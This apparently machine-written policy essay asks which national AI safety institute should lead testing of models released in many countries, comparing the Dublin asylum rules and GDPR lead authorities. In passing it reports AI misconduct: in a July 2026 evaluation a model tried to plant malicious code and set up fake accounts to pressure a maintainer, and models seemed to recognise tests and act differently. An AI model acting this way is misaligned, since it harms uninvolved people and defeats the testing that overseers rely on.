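# Which national AI safety institute should lead when one model is released in many countries

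## The institutes that test AI models and the asylum rules used as evidence

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models or studies their risks. The names vary and keep changing. Britain's is now the AI Security Institute, and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A developer can release one model in dozens of countries on the same day, and several institutes may want to test it, preferably before release. There is no agreed rule for which institute should lead.

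The release of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 suggests what can happen without a lead institute. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the two are a single model. Anthropic, an American company, released Fable to the public with strict safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and gave Mythos, which has looser safeguards, only to vetted users. The British institute did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release. According to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this had never happened with an Anthropic model before.

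A likely reason came out about three weeks later. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until the US government had tested them, and Anthropic appeared to have complied. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, a senior official explained the request to Politico by saying "Because they're American companies", and added that Washington wanted to be sure its own systems were secure before partners got the models. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request, which The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) presents as a softer stance on international safety work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days, which is the time between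 the press reports of the request and of its withdrawal. The wait for Mythos 5.1 had begun by 1 September, so it was probably nearer six weeks.

During those weeks there was a rule of sorts that the developer's home state, determined only by where the company has its seat, went first. A lead institute would do more than go first, because it alone would be responsible for ensuring that someone carries out a given task on a given model and that the other institutes learn the result. The White House request, as the press described it, gave the US priority without that responsibility.

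### Testing before release and follow-up after an incident

Pre-deployment testing is evaluation of a model by an outside body before its developer releases it. It normally starts with an access agreement, usually voluntary, under which a developer lets an institute test a model. CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers frequently hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from other agencies can take part, some testing can take place in classified environments, and the agreements also cover work after release.

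An institute without an agreement can still wait for release day and use the model like any other customer. But Fable 5.1 blocks some of the cybersecurity and biology requests that a government tester would want to try, so the tester would mostly learn how well the blocking works. To find out what the underlying model could do for someone who got past the safeguards or stole the model, the institute needs the developer's help. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the next version, released in November, so the problem remains. It is smaller for an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Any institute can test such a model after release without asking permission, and needs the developer only for access before release.

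Each institute reports its findings to the developer and to its own government. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through testing, and NIST describes CAISI's agreements as a way to achieve voluntary product improvements. Neither institute can block a release itself.

Incident follow-up covers notice, evidence, investigation, correction and checking after a released or internally used model causes harm or nearly does. The British institute had to do much of this work after an incident in its own cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, when models took unsanctioned actions against real people who had no part in the exercise. In the worst case, Mythos 5, an earlier Anthropic model, tried to slip malicious code into someone else's software and set up fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted,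 according to the AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). The institute published an incident report, tightened the isolation and monitoring of its tests, and then investigated why the model behaved as it did. Anthropic ran a separate analysis.

This case was unusual because the investigator already held much of the evidence. In most incidents, the developer will have the logs, the victims may live in several countries, and the first step, notice, will depend on someone telling an institute. President Trump's new AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents with their models, according to The Straits Times. Foreign institutes may never see those reports, which matters for any country where the harm occurs.

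### Who can compel access and who has to ask

The British institute has no legal power to make a company share a model, so it has to ask for access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that only legislation could change that. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, gives the European Commission's AI Office legal powers to evaluate general-purpose models.

The American arrangements are voluntary on paper. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and the text, in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a framework under which developers could do three things:

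- ask the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model";
- give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners.

Under a further clause, nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, after consulting other officials and based on classified tests of cyber capability. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. The administration finalised the framework in August but had not made it public when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026)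 appeared in September. A foreign institute planning its own testing therefore could not look up which models the US would want to see first.

The word "voluntary" also understates the pressure a home state can apply. Kelly reports that in June the US imposed temporary export restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect barred foreign users from both. A company that has been through that may not treat a White House request as entirely optional. In practice, then, the British institute needs consent from both the developer and the American government to test an American model early, while CAISI needs only the developer's.

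A rule that gave the lead to "the American institute" would have to specify which body that is or leave the US government to decide, because three American bodies have a role. CAISI is the industry's main point of contact in government for testing, the NSA's director decides which models are covered, and the Office of the National Cyber Director made the September request.

### What the international network does

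The institutes already have a common forum. CAISI founded it in November 2024, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, but by February 2026 it had dropped "safety" from its name and become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK is its Network Coordinator for 2026.

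The new name describes the work accurately. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out the points of agreement that the members listed after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. They agreed that evaluators should state what a test is for before running it, report their methods fully enough for others to repeat the work, check their results for errors, and take account of different languages and cultures. The members left open, among other questions, how much to disclose about dangerous capabilities and how flexible a template for test reports should be.

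They met again in Seoul, alongside the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, and completed a first guidance document at about the same time. It covers choosing benchmarks, making evaluations comparable, logging results, and elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. It is intended for third-party evaluators in general (AI Security Institute, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026).

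None of this assigns a model to a particular institute. The institute's accounts of the two meetings describe no procedure for a member to claim a model, test it on behalf of the others or pass it to a better-equipped member. The closest thing is a paper from the French institute on what evaluators should do when time, computing power, access and expertise are short. It recommends first working out which decision a test will inform, and starting with light tests to see whether deeper ones are worthwhile. This is sensible advice for one institute managing its own queue, but it doesn't explain how to divide the work among ten institutes.

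The shared methods would still be useful to a lead institute. Reliance means accepting another institute's test result instead of running one's own test, and no institute can sensibly do that without knowing how the other ran its test. A paper from the Canadian institute argues for as much transparency as possible, but with "selective disclosure" to withhold sensitive material on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear hazards. This makes reliance difficult, because other governments would probably most want to check those results themselves.

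The US is still a member of the network. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting, NIST described continuing participation in February 2026, and the AI Security Institute still counted the US among the ten members after Seoul. Some papers say the US has withdrawn from the network's joint testing, in which several institutes run the same evaluation. That could be true, since none of this evidence concerns joint tests, but there is no official confirmation. NIST says its aims in taking part include advocating for US interests and promoting practices that "reflect American values". A government can share methods on those terms and still insist on seeing its own companies' models first, as the US did in September.

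### How the Dublin system works

For decades the EU has had to decide which national authority should handle another kind of cross-border case, the asylum claim. Its rules, known as the Dublin system, make one state responsible for each claim. They apply in all EU states and a few neighbours, including Norway and Switzerland.

The asylum rules are meant to ensure that a single state examines each claim, so that nobody applies in several countries at once or goes from one country to the next without a hearing. They are also meant to settle quickly which state is responsible, because the procedure for examining a claim doesn't start until then.

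When someone applies for asylum in Germany, for example, officials don't look at the merits until they have worked through a hierarchy of criteria, a ranked list of tests in which the first that fits decides which state is responsible. If the criteria make Spain responsible, Germany sends Spain a take-charge request, asking it to accept the claim. If the person has already applied in Spain, Germany instead sends a take-back request, asking Spain to resume the earlier case. If Spain agrees, Germany issues a decision, which the applicant can challenge in court, and then arranges the transfer, the applicant's physical move to Spain. Germany can also keep the case under the sovereignty clause, which lets a state examine a claim even when another state is responsible.

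In 2025 states issued about 120,000 decisions on Dublin requests and carried out about 18,000 transfers, according to provisional data in the European Union Agency for Asylum (EUAA) report *Section 6. Responsibility for an application for international protection*.

Those figures were recorded under the Dublin III Regulation. The Asylum and Migration Management Regulation replaced it in 2026, so almost all the evidence on how the system performs comes from the older rules. Euronews' *What to know about the EU's new migration and asylum reforms* (2026) gives a start date of 12 June, which is when the wider package of migration laws took effect. The regulation that replaces Dublin III applies from 1 July, which fits the EUAA's "by July 2026". The new regulation keeps the basic design and adds a solidarity mechanism, under which states help those under migratory pressure by taking people, paying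 or sending support.

### Why compare the two

Nobody seems to have proposed modelling AI testing on the Dublin asylum rules, so the comparison has no literature behind it and needs checking at each step. Asylum seekers have rights and can only be in one place, whereas a developer can give several institutes access to the same model at once. EU law binds the Dublin states and courts enforce it, while the network's members have made no comparable commitments to each other.

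Governments may also have the opposite incentive with AI models. States often try to avoid responsibility for asylum claims, but in September 2026 two governments both wanted the model. Governments might be less eager to do the slow and expensive parts of the work, or to take on models that attract less attention. In those cases the more likely problem is free-riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to provide it.

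The two systems are compared because both must assign cross-border cases that could go to any of several national bodies, whose capacities differ widely. Stan notes that Bloomberg describes the British institute as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, which would leave the nine other network members with less. The Greek and Portuguese offices that run the Dublin asylum rules were short of staff throughout 2025. An AI rule would also need a way to hand a testing or incident case from one institute to another, and Dublin officials have years of experience with requests that other states refused and transfers that never took place.

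## Deciding which tasks need a single lead

Testing a model involves several tasks, and they don't all need the same arrangement. An institute first has to get access to the model. It can then test for dangerous abilities, mainly help with cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and loss of control (a model acting against the wishes of the people running it). The tests should work in languages other than English. Institutes also check the safeguards (the refusals and filters meant to stop misuse), tell other governments what they found, and test again when the developer updates the model.

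One institute could do a task alone, several could do it independently, or countries could give it to a common body. A single lead makes most sense for securing access to the model, informing other governments and retesting. For the worst dangers, it is worth having two institutes run the tests independently.

### How a model differs from an asylum claim

Several institutes can examine a model at the same time, whereas an asylum seeker can be in only one country, so much of the case for exclusive responsibility doesn't apply to models. Two states that examined the same asylum claim could reach opposite decisions about whether the person may stay, but a disagreement between two institutes about a model only shows that one of their tests needs to be rechecked.

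The Dublin system's difficulty transferring asylum seekers between countries is weak evidence about AI testing, which doesn't require anyone to move. Its delays are more useful evidence, because time before a model's release is limited and the developer's engineers can support only so many outside testers.

States must decide asylum claims, whereas most AI safety institutes only advise. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that only the EU's member of the network had a regulatory role. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) said the institute was "not seeking to mandate requirements". If no institute tests a model, the developer can usually release it anyway. Deadlines in the Dublin asylum system work because a state that misses one can end up responsible for the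 claim, and the applicant has a right to an answer. A deadline for institutes could settle which one should test a model, but it couldn't guarantee that the test happens.

The developer can also refuse a tester or choose a different one. Dublin states can settle responsibility among themselves and then inform the applicant, who has little say. Institutes, by contrast, could agree that Britain should lead and then find that the developer, or its government, won't give Britain access. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, quotes a US official's explanation of the September request: "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". If so, the request was standing practice, and any agreed ranking of institutes would have to work despite it. Asylum applicants don't always go where the Dublin rules send them,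 and a developer has more ways than they do to avoid an assignment it doesn't want.

Models also change faster than asylum claims. Only about ten weeks separated Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. If institutes used a Dublin-style procedure for each version, they could still be choosing the lead for one when the next came out, so it would probably be better to assign a whole family of models to one institute for a fixed period.

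### What a second test is worth

Suppose a model can do something dangerous and a competent team has a 30% chance of missing it. If a second team tests independently, the chance that both miss it is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. A third independent team lowers it to 2.7%. The 30% is illustrative, since there seem to be no published figures for how often institutes miss dangerous capabilities, but at any miss rate the second team helps more than the third.

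This depends on the teams being independent. Teams that use the same tasks, software and prompts tend to miss the same things. If *r* is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss is 0.09 + 0.21*r*. At *r* = 0.5 that is about 20%, so the second team removes only half as much risk as an independent one would. At *r* = 1 it is 30%, so the second test adds nothing.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several national institutes already use Inspect, the British institute's open-source testing software, and they would like it to become the industry standard. That would make results easier to compare, but the teams would also be more likely to repeat each other's mistakes. In a joint exercise in July 2025, the models ran into faults in the test machines on 13–40% of the cybersecurity tasks they failed, according to the AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*.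 The tasks were still solvable, but the faults may have made the models look less capable than they were. A second institute using the same machines would probably have made the same error.

Lara Thurnherr, a researcher at King's College London, also warns in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) that institutes which avoid all duplication could end up with a research "monoculture". She writes that several institutes should scrutinise some results while the field is young.

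The costs are real too:

- **Time.** If a second institute took 30 days after the 30 that the US framework allows the government, the release could slip by two months. Testing in parallel avoids this, but then the developer has to support two teams at once.
- **False alarms.** If each team wrongly reports a danger 5% of the time, and one report is enough to raise the alarm, two independent teams raise a false alarm almost 10% of the time. That is acceptable if an alarm leads to a closer look, and less so if it stops a release.
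- **Leaks.** Every institute with access is another place from which secrets can escape. Thurnherr would not share pre-release access or results with the whole network by default, though she allows for sharing with trusted allies. Leaks could help rival companies and hostile states, and developers who are free to withhold information might start doing so.

Two or three teams therefore seem reasonable for the most dangerous capabilities. Ten would add little detection and a lot of exposure.

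### What happened when the institutes tested together

The network's three joint exercises are the best evidence on how institutes can share work.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leads | US, UK and Singapore | Singapore, Japan and UK | Singapore (data leaks and fraud); UK (cybersecurity) |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Two anonymous models in each half |
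| Languages | 14, in one of three tests | 10 | 9, in the leaks and fraud half |
| Subject | Maths, reading and multilingual ability | Safeguards and cyber skills | AI agents, which plan and use tools |

The first exercise showed how easily institutes can get different results from the same model. When the three leads tested Llama on school maths problems, Singapore first recorded a score of 89.9%, Britain 94.8% and the US 96.4%. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the teams shared code and logs and traced the gap to differences in how their software read the answers and how long it let the model reason. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

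Britain and the US deliberately used different prompts on a reading test. Britain gave the model basic instructions, and it scored 73.3. The US spent longer refining its prompt and had the model reason step by step, and it scored 82.7. If the test had measured a dangerous capability, the higher score would matter more, because a determined attacker would also put effort into the prompt. A lead institute that tested with little effort could badly understate the danger, which is another reason to have a second team with its own methods.

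The US ran the 14-language test alone, with worked examples in English. Members later concluded that native speakers could help make such tests more balanced, and used them in the second exercise. Singapore ran the safeguard tests in all ten languages, and members then graded the answers in languages their staff knew. An automated grader, itself a language model, disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones (Vij, Chua and colleagues, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, 2026). Often the model had opened with a warning but then given harmful help, and the automated grader had not flagged it.

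English results were a poor guide to results in other languages. Safeguards were generally a little weaker outside English, but English did worse on privacy. Local law also affected what a prompt tested. One prompt involved the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which Vij and colleagues note expired in Canada in 2016. The Canadian team, which graded the Cantonese answers by Canadian law, pointed out that the prompt no longer tested for wrongdoing.

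Britain ran the cybersecurity part of the same exercise, using a public benchmark and one from France. Japan and South Korea supplied translations. This time the members agreed on their prompts beforehand, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) credits this with speeding up the review.

By July 2025 the work was divided in a more complex way. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore ran the main tests for leaks and fraud while France and South Korea tried variations. France contributed an existing set of tasks, and Kenya wrote ten new ones on fraud. In the cybersecurity half, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the same baseline tests, and then each changed different settings. Canada, Kenya and South Korea joined them for the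 analysis.

The US did not participate, although the exercise used cybersecurity test code from CAISI. Its absence fits the claim that the US has withdrawn from joint testing, but missing one exercise doesn't prove it.

The three exercises show that institutes can divide work by subject and language when one coordinates and the others contribute what they are good at. But they were a fairly easy test of this arrangement. They were meant to improve methods, no release depended on the results, and the published accounts don't mention any unreleased model. None of them covered biological weapons, where secrecy would make sharing much harder.

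### Dividing the work by theme or region

Some people proposed dividing the work before the institutes had much experience of doing so. *AI Safety Institutes*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, suggests that countries could specialise by geography or theme. CSIS thought in 2024 that it was too early to assign responsibilities, but that members could later build on their strengths. Until then, the American, British and Singaporean institutes could do more of the work while newer members made specialised contributions.

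Dividing the work by region makes sense for languages and local law, but much less for cyberattacks, since a model that can break into a bank's computers in Paris can probably do the same in Nairobi.

Dividing the work by theme is better for those dangers. An institute that tests for biological risks every month will get better at it and has a reason to keep specialist staff. In *Looking Ahead*, Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025) suggest that the British institute could lead research into new testing methods and the most advanced capabilities, while the EU's AI Office works on standard frameworks and on building tests into regulation. They also want clear policies on "who evaluates which systems". But they warn that specialising works badly when the results are useful in only one country or reflect one government's politics.

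Specialisation also creates a single point of failure. If the network had made Britain its only cybersecurity tester, the US request of September 2026 could have left the other members with no usable early cyber results. Each theme needs a second institute as well as a lead, preferably one that doesn't depend on the same government's goodwill.

### Giving the work to a common body

The EU already has a common body for general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots. Under the AI Act, the European Commission supervises them through its AI Office, and the member states do not. The Act's enforcement powers over these models took effect on 2 August 2026. They let the Commission evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's August 2026 article *The EU can now inspect AI models, block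 market access, and fine providers 3%...*.

So France and Germany have no reason to argue about which of them should supervise a new model. The EU divides asylum claims among its member states, but it chose to supervise these models centrally. This is probably the strongest objection to using Dublin as a template. But central supervision hasn't ended national testing. France's institute, for instance, ran its own variation in the July 2025 exercise.

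The AI Office would be an awkward lead for countries outside the EU, because its powers come from EU law and concern the EU market. It was also slow to start testing. As of March 2025, it had not carried out any technical evaluations, according to Thurnherr and colleagues, though it took part in the cybersecurity tests that summer. Developers may also be more guarded with a regulator that can fine them than with a body that only advises, and the US government is unlikely to let an EU regulator lead on American models.

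A new international body would avoid some of these problems. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which could grow out of the network. It would harmonise national rules and monitor compliance, and countries would join partly because membership could be a condition for buying advanced chips. Belfield expects institutions like this to take years or decades to build. The agency would also have less to monitor than Belfield assumes, since the American framework is voluntary and the British institute isn't asking for mandatory rules.

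For now, a common body outside the EU could realistically do some of the administration, such as keeping a register of who is testing what. The network's coordinator could do this without new powers.

### Which arrangement suits each task

| Task | Suggested arrangement |
|---|---|
| Securing access | One lead, negotiating for the others too |
| Cyber testing | One lead and one independent team |
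| Biological testing | Two institutes with security-cleared staff |
| Loss-of-control testing | Two or three teams with different methods |
| Testing in different languages | Shared among native speakers, with one coordinator |
| Checking safeguards | Two teams before release, any institute afterwards |
| Telling other governments | One lead |
| Retesting after updates | The same lead as before |

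One institute should negotiate **access**, because a developer that faces ten separate requests may well refuse most of them. The lead should arrange for the developer to give access directly to the second team and any others that need it, rather than pass the model on itself and risk a leak. Other institutes should stay free to approach the developer themselves, in case the lead uses its position to keep them out. In the EU, the AI Office can also fall back on its legal powers.

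The three kinds of danger testing need different amounts of repetition. Cybersecurity has public benchmarks and shared software, so a second team is fairly cheap, and it is worth having if it does more than rerun the lead's test. Biological testing involves information that few governments will share with nine others, so two trusted institutes could compare results privately and give the rest only their conclusions.

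Testing for loss of control benefits most from variety in test settings, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. If every institute used the same artificial setting, a model that recognised it as a test could mislead them all. Seah and colleagues found some signs of such recognition in July 2025. One model carried out the harmful task of making up a false identity while remarking on the responsible use of "such simulations".

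For testing in different languages, the joint exercises already offer a workable approach in which one institute runs the tests and native speakers grade the answers. Automated graders can't yet replace those speakers. In July 2025, the two automated graders disagreed with human graders on about 23% and 28% of cases.

**Safeguards** are different because an attacker needs to find only one gap. More testers find more gaps, and after release any institute can look for them without special access. The lead's job would then be to collect the findings and get them to the developer quickly, without spreading instructions for getting past the safeguards.

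**Telling other governments** should be one institute's job, because otherwise each institute could assume another has already done it. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which makes the Canadian institute's case for openness, and NAAIMES (2026), the network's shared guidance, are both written for evaluators. A government that has to warn another needs something shorter and faster.

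Even a careful summary can contain mistakes. Seah and colleagues tested two models on cybersecurity tasks and found that Model E did worse when the testers made its output more random, while Model F was unaffected. The AI Security Institute's summary of the same exercise reverses the two models. Nobody was using that sentence to decide whether to release a model, but a lead's reports should include enough of the underlying data for others to catch such mistakes.

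**Retesting** should normally stay with the institute that tested the earlier version. In the maths test of November 2024, small differences in software changed one institute's score by more than six percentage points. If a different institute tested the update, a difference of that size could come from the model or from the new setup, and it would take time to find out which. The original lead can rerun its old tests quickly and call in the second team if the results have changed or the developer has added a major new ability.

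## Choosing and ranking the criteria that pick the lead

If one institute will secure access, inform other governments and retest updates, the institutes need a way to choose it. They could negotiate over each model, but releases are so frequent that they might not agree before launch. A ranked list of criteria like the Dublin Regulation's would be quicker, but the asylum statistics suggest that states may not use such a list as its drafters intended.

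### Dublin's criteria in order

The Dublin III Regulation ranked its criteria like this:

1. Minors and family. An unaccompanied child's claim goes to a state where a parent, sibling or certain other relatives legally live, if that is best for the child. An adult's claim goes to the state where a spouse, partner or minor child already has protection or is waiting for a first decision.
2. Residence documents and visas. The state that issued the document is responsible.
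3. Irregular entry. The state whose outer border the person crossed without permission is responsible, but only for 12 months after the crossing.
4. Visa-free entry. If the person didn't need a visa, the state they entered is responsible. (A minor rule for airport transit areas follows.)
5. First application. If nothing else fits, the state where the person first applied is responsible.

After family, the general idea is that the state that let the person in should deal with the claim.

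### How states used the criteria in 2024

States sent each other about 171,000 requests in 2024, according to *The Implementation of the Dublin III Regulation in 2024* (2025) from the Asylum Information Database (AIDA), which is run by an alliance of refugee organisations. Of those, 69% were take-back requests, for people who had already applied in another state. The ranking hardly mattered for these requests, because the earlier application is generally enough for an official to send one without working through the ranked criteria.

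The other 31% were take-charge requests, to which the hierarchy does apply. States based 87% of these on a visa, a residence document or irregular entry, and only 6% on family. Family ranks first in the hierarchy but was the basis for about 1.7% of all requests.

The most likely explanation is that some criteria are much easier to prove than others. Dublin states share a fingerprint database, and EU states also share one for visas. A match in either more or less settles the question, so an official who has one has little reason to look for relatives. Proving family ties takes documents, which people who have fled often don't have. AIDA describes reports from Greece that other states ask for official translations, unnecessary DNA tests and age assessments of unaccompanied children. According to the requesting states' figures, only 26% of decisions on family requests were positive, compared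 with 66% for all requests.

The 1.7% figure probably exaggerates the neglect, though. If someone applies in the country where their family lives, no state needs to send a request, so the case doesn't appear in these figures. The definition of family is also narrow and excludes an adult's brothers and sisters. Greece and Bulgaria based more than half of their requests on family, while Germany, which sent the most requests, did so in 1.2% of cases. Geography may explain some of that gap, since people who apply in Greece often have relatives further north, and people who apply in Germany may already have joined theirs. But it doesn't explain why states turn down so many of the family requests they receive.

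The regulation that replaced Dublin III keeps roughly the same order. It also makes irregular entry, one of the easiest criteria to prove, even stronger by extending it from 12 months to 20.

For AI, this suggests that a criterion will have little effect, however high it ranks, unless it can be proved quickly and without dispute. It also suggests that the first institute to get a model may keep it in most cases, even if nobody planned that. Each candidate criterion therefore raises the questions of what would prove that it is met, who could manipulate it, and which institutes would end up with the work.

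### The developer's home state

The simplest criterion is the developer's home country. It can be checked in a company register in minutes, and few companies would move their headquarters to get a friendlier tester. But most of the work would fall on one institute, CAISI in the United States. Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI are all American, and all five have testing agreements with CAISI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

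The US applied something close to this criterion in 2026, which gives some evidence of how it works. Early in the year, the order of testing was fairly open. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos but kept it from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in the world's networks. The British institute was the only government body outside the US to receive it for testing, and published its findings six days after the announcement, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

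In June the US government began to intervene in model releases. The export restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came after the Commerce Department raised concerns that users could get past the models' safeguards, and Anthropic withdrew both. The administration also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both developers.

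The voluntary testing framework followed in August. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, were assigned to design it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The framework is unpublished, but people briefed on White House meetings described it to reporters. It covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and defines neither term clearly, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). During the 30-day review, the developer has to limit its employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and log who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models nearly ready for release.

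The framework matters for choosing a lead because various officials carry out the review, which leaves a foreign institute with no single counterpart to ask for results. It was also unclear whether any foreign government would count as a "trusted partner" with early access.

In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations and did not submit it to the British institute. Business Matters' *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad "as quickly as possible". It also quotes Britain's Cabinet Office, which said only that the institute was still working closely with Anthropic and others. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported the White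 House request.

The US official's claim that this was standing practice is hard to reconcile with the British institute's test of OpenAI's Astra, which Business Matters dates to the week of Astra's release in early September. Both could be true if the US had already finished testing Astra, but nobody has said so publicly.

The US had two reasons for going first, the developers' nationality and the security of its own systems, and the second is better. A government that learns early what a model can break into has a chance to fix its own systems. But Britain had the same reason to test early. Fable 5.1, the public version of the same model, was already on sale, and Anthropic rated the two versions' cyber capabilities as the strongest of any model it had released. Anthropic had found no critical way past Fable's safeguards, but the British institute had no chance to check the underlying model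 before release.

Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied for the change that the Telegraph reported on 11 October. The next day he confirmed that the institute would keep testing models before release, and said he wanted to make Britain one of the hardest countries to attack with AI. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Next Web's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026).

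The home-state criterion worked well for choosing who goes first, because nobody disputed that Anthropic and OpenAI were American. But it came with no obligations, so the US didn't have to give the British institute a date, a result or a reason, and could make the same request again at any time. The wait for Mythos 5.1 was already longer than the 30 days the framework allows, although the White House may not have made the request under the framework. A home-state criterion would need a time limit and a duty to share results.

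It would also need to define the home state. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is American. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cites a Telegraph report that the White House had restored British access to DeepMind's unreleased models as well, which suggests that Washington treats them as American. The clearest test is probably where the company with the final say over a release has its headquarters.

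### The EU's lead authority for data protection

The EU has used a similar rule for data protection since 2018. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the authority in the country where a company has its main establishment leads on cross-border cases within the EU. The main establishment is normally the company's central administration in the EU, unless another EU office makes the decisions about personal data. The lead authority investigates and drafts a decision, and the other authorities can object. If they can't agree, the European Data Protection Board, on which they all sit, makes a binding decision.

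This rule is easier to manipulate than one based on worldwide headquarters, because a foreign company can choose where to put its European office. Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok all chose Ireland. When the Italian authority temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI had no EU establishment and therefore no lead authority. In February 2024 it made its Dublin company responsible for European users' data, and the Irish authority became its lead authority.

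As a result, cases are heavily concentrated in Ireland. The law firm DLA Piper counted about €5.9 billion in GDPR fines imposed by European authorities by January 2025. Ireland accounted for about €3.5 billion, or about 60% of the total, with little more than 1% of the EU's population. Fines are a rough measure because a few very large ones make up most of the total, but they show where the biggest companies' cases go.

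Critics say that Ireland became a bottleneck. In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, which campaigns for tougher enforcement, calculated that 98% of the 164 major cases led by Ireland were still unresolved. The Irish regulator disputed such criticism. But other authorities were also dissatisfied, and in the same year they used the board to push for a larger fine against WhatsApp. Ireland had proposed €30–50 million and eventually imposed €225 million.

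The EU has since reformed the procedure but kept the rule for choosing the lead. Under a regulation adopted in November 2025, which applies from April 2027, the lead normally has 15 months to produce a draft decision, and up to 12 more in complex cases. It must also send the other authorities an early summary of the main issues. The EU apparently found it easier to set deadlines for slow leads than to agree on a different way of choosing them. Fifteen months would be too long for an AI model that its developer will replace in ten weeks, but safety institutes could use the same remedy with shorter deadlines.

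### The other candidates

The place of first release resembles Dublin's entry criteria. A launch announcement proves it, but the developer controls it completely. A company that wanted a lenient tester could launch in that tester's country an hour early, and if a company launched everywhere at once, the criterion wouldn't pick a lead. Pre-deployment testing also has to start before the release, so the institutes would be relying on the developer's plans. If companies kept launching at home first, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, the work would go to the US anyway.

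An existing access agreement is a better criterion, because it shows that a developer is willing to work with an institute. The institute should have a signed document to prove it, but governments can be secretive about these arrangements. In January 2026 a member of the British parliament asked whether the country's institute had tested the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records Narayan's answer that the government doesn't give "a running commentary" on models being tested. To use this criterion, the institutes would at least have to tell each other which agreements they have.

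A signed agreement can also be of little use, as the British institute discovered in September. It would be safer to require the developer to confirm in writing that it will provide this particular model by a certain date. Even then, the developer decides whom to sign with, so it could choose the least demanding institute. Most of the work would go to the American and British institutes. Smaller developers may have no agreement, and people briefed on the US framework expected it to leave out many companies with less advanced systems.

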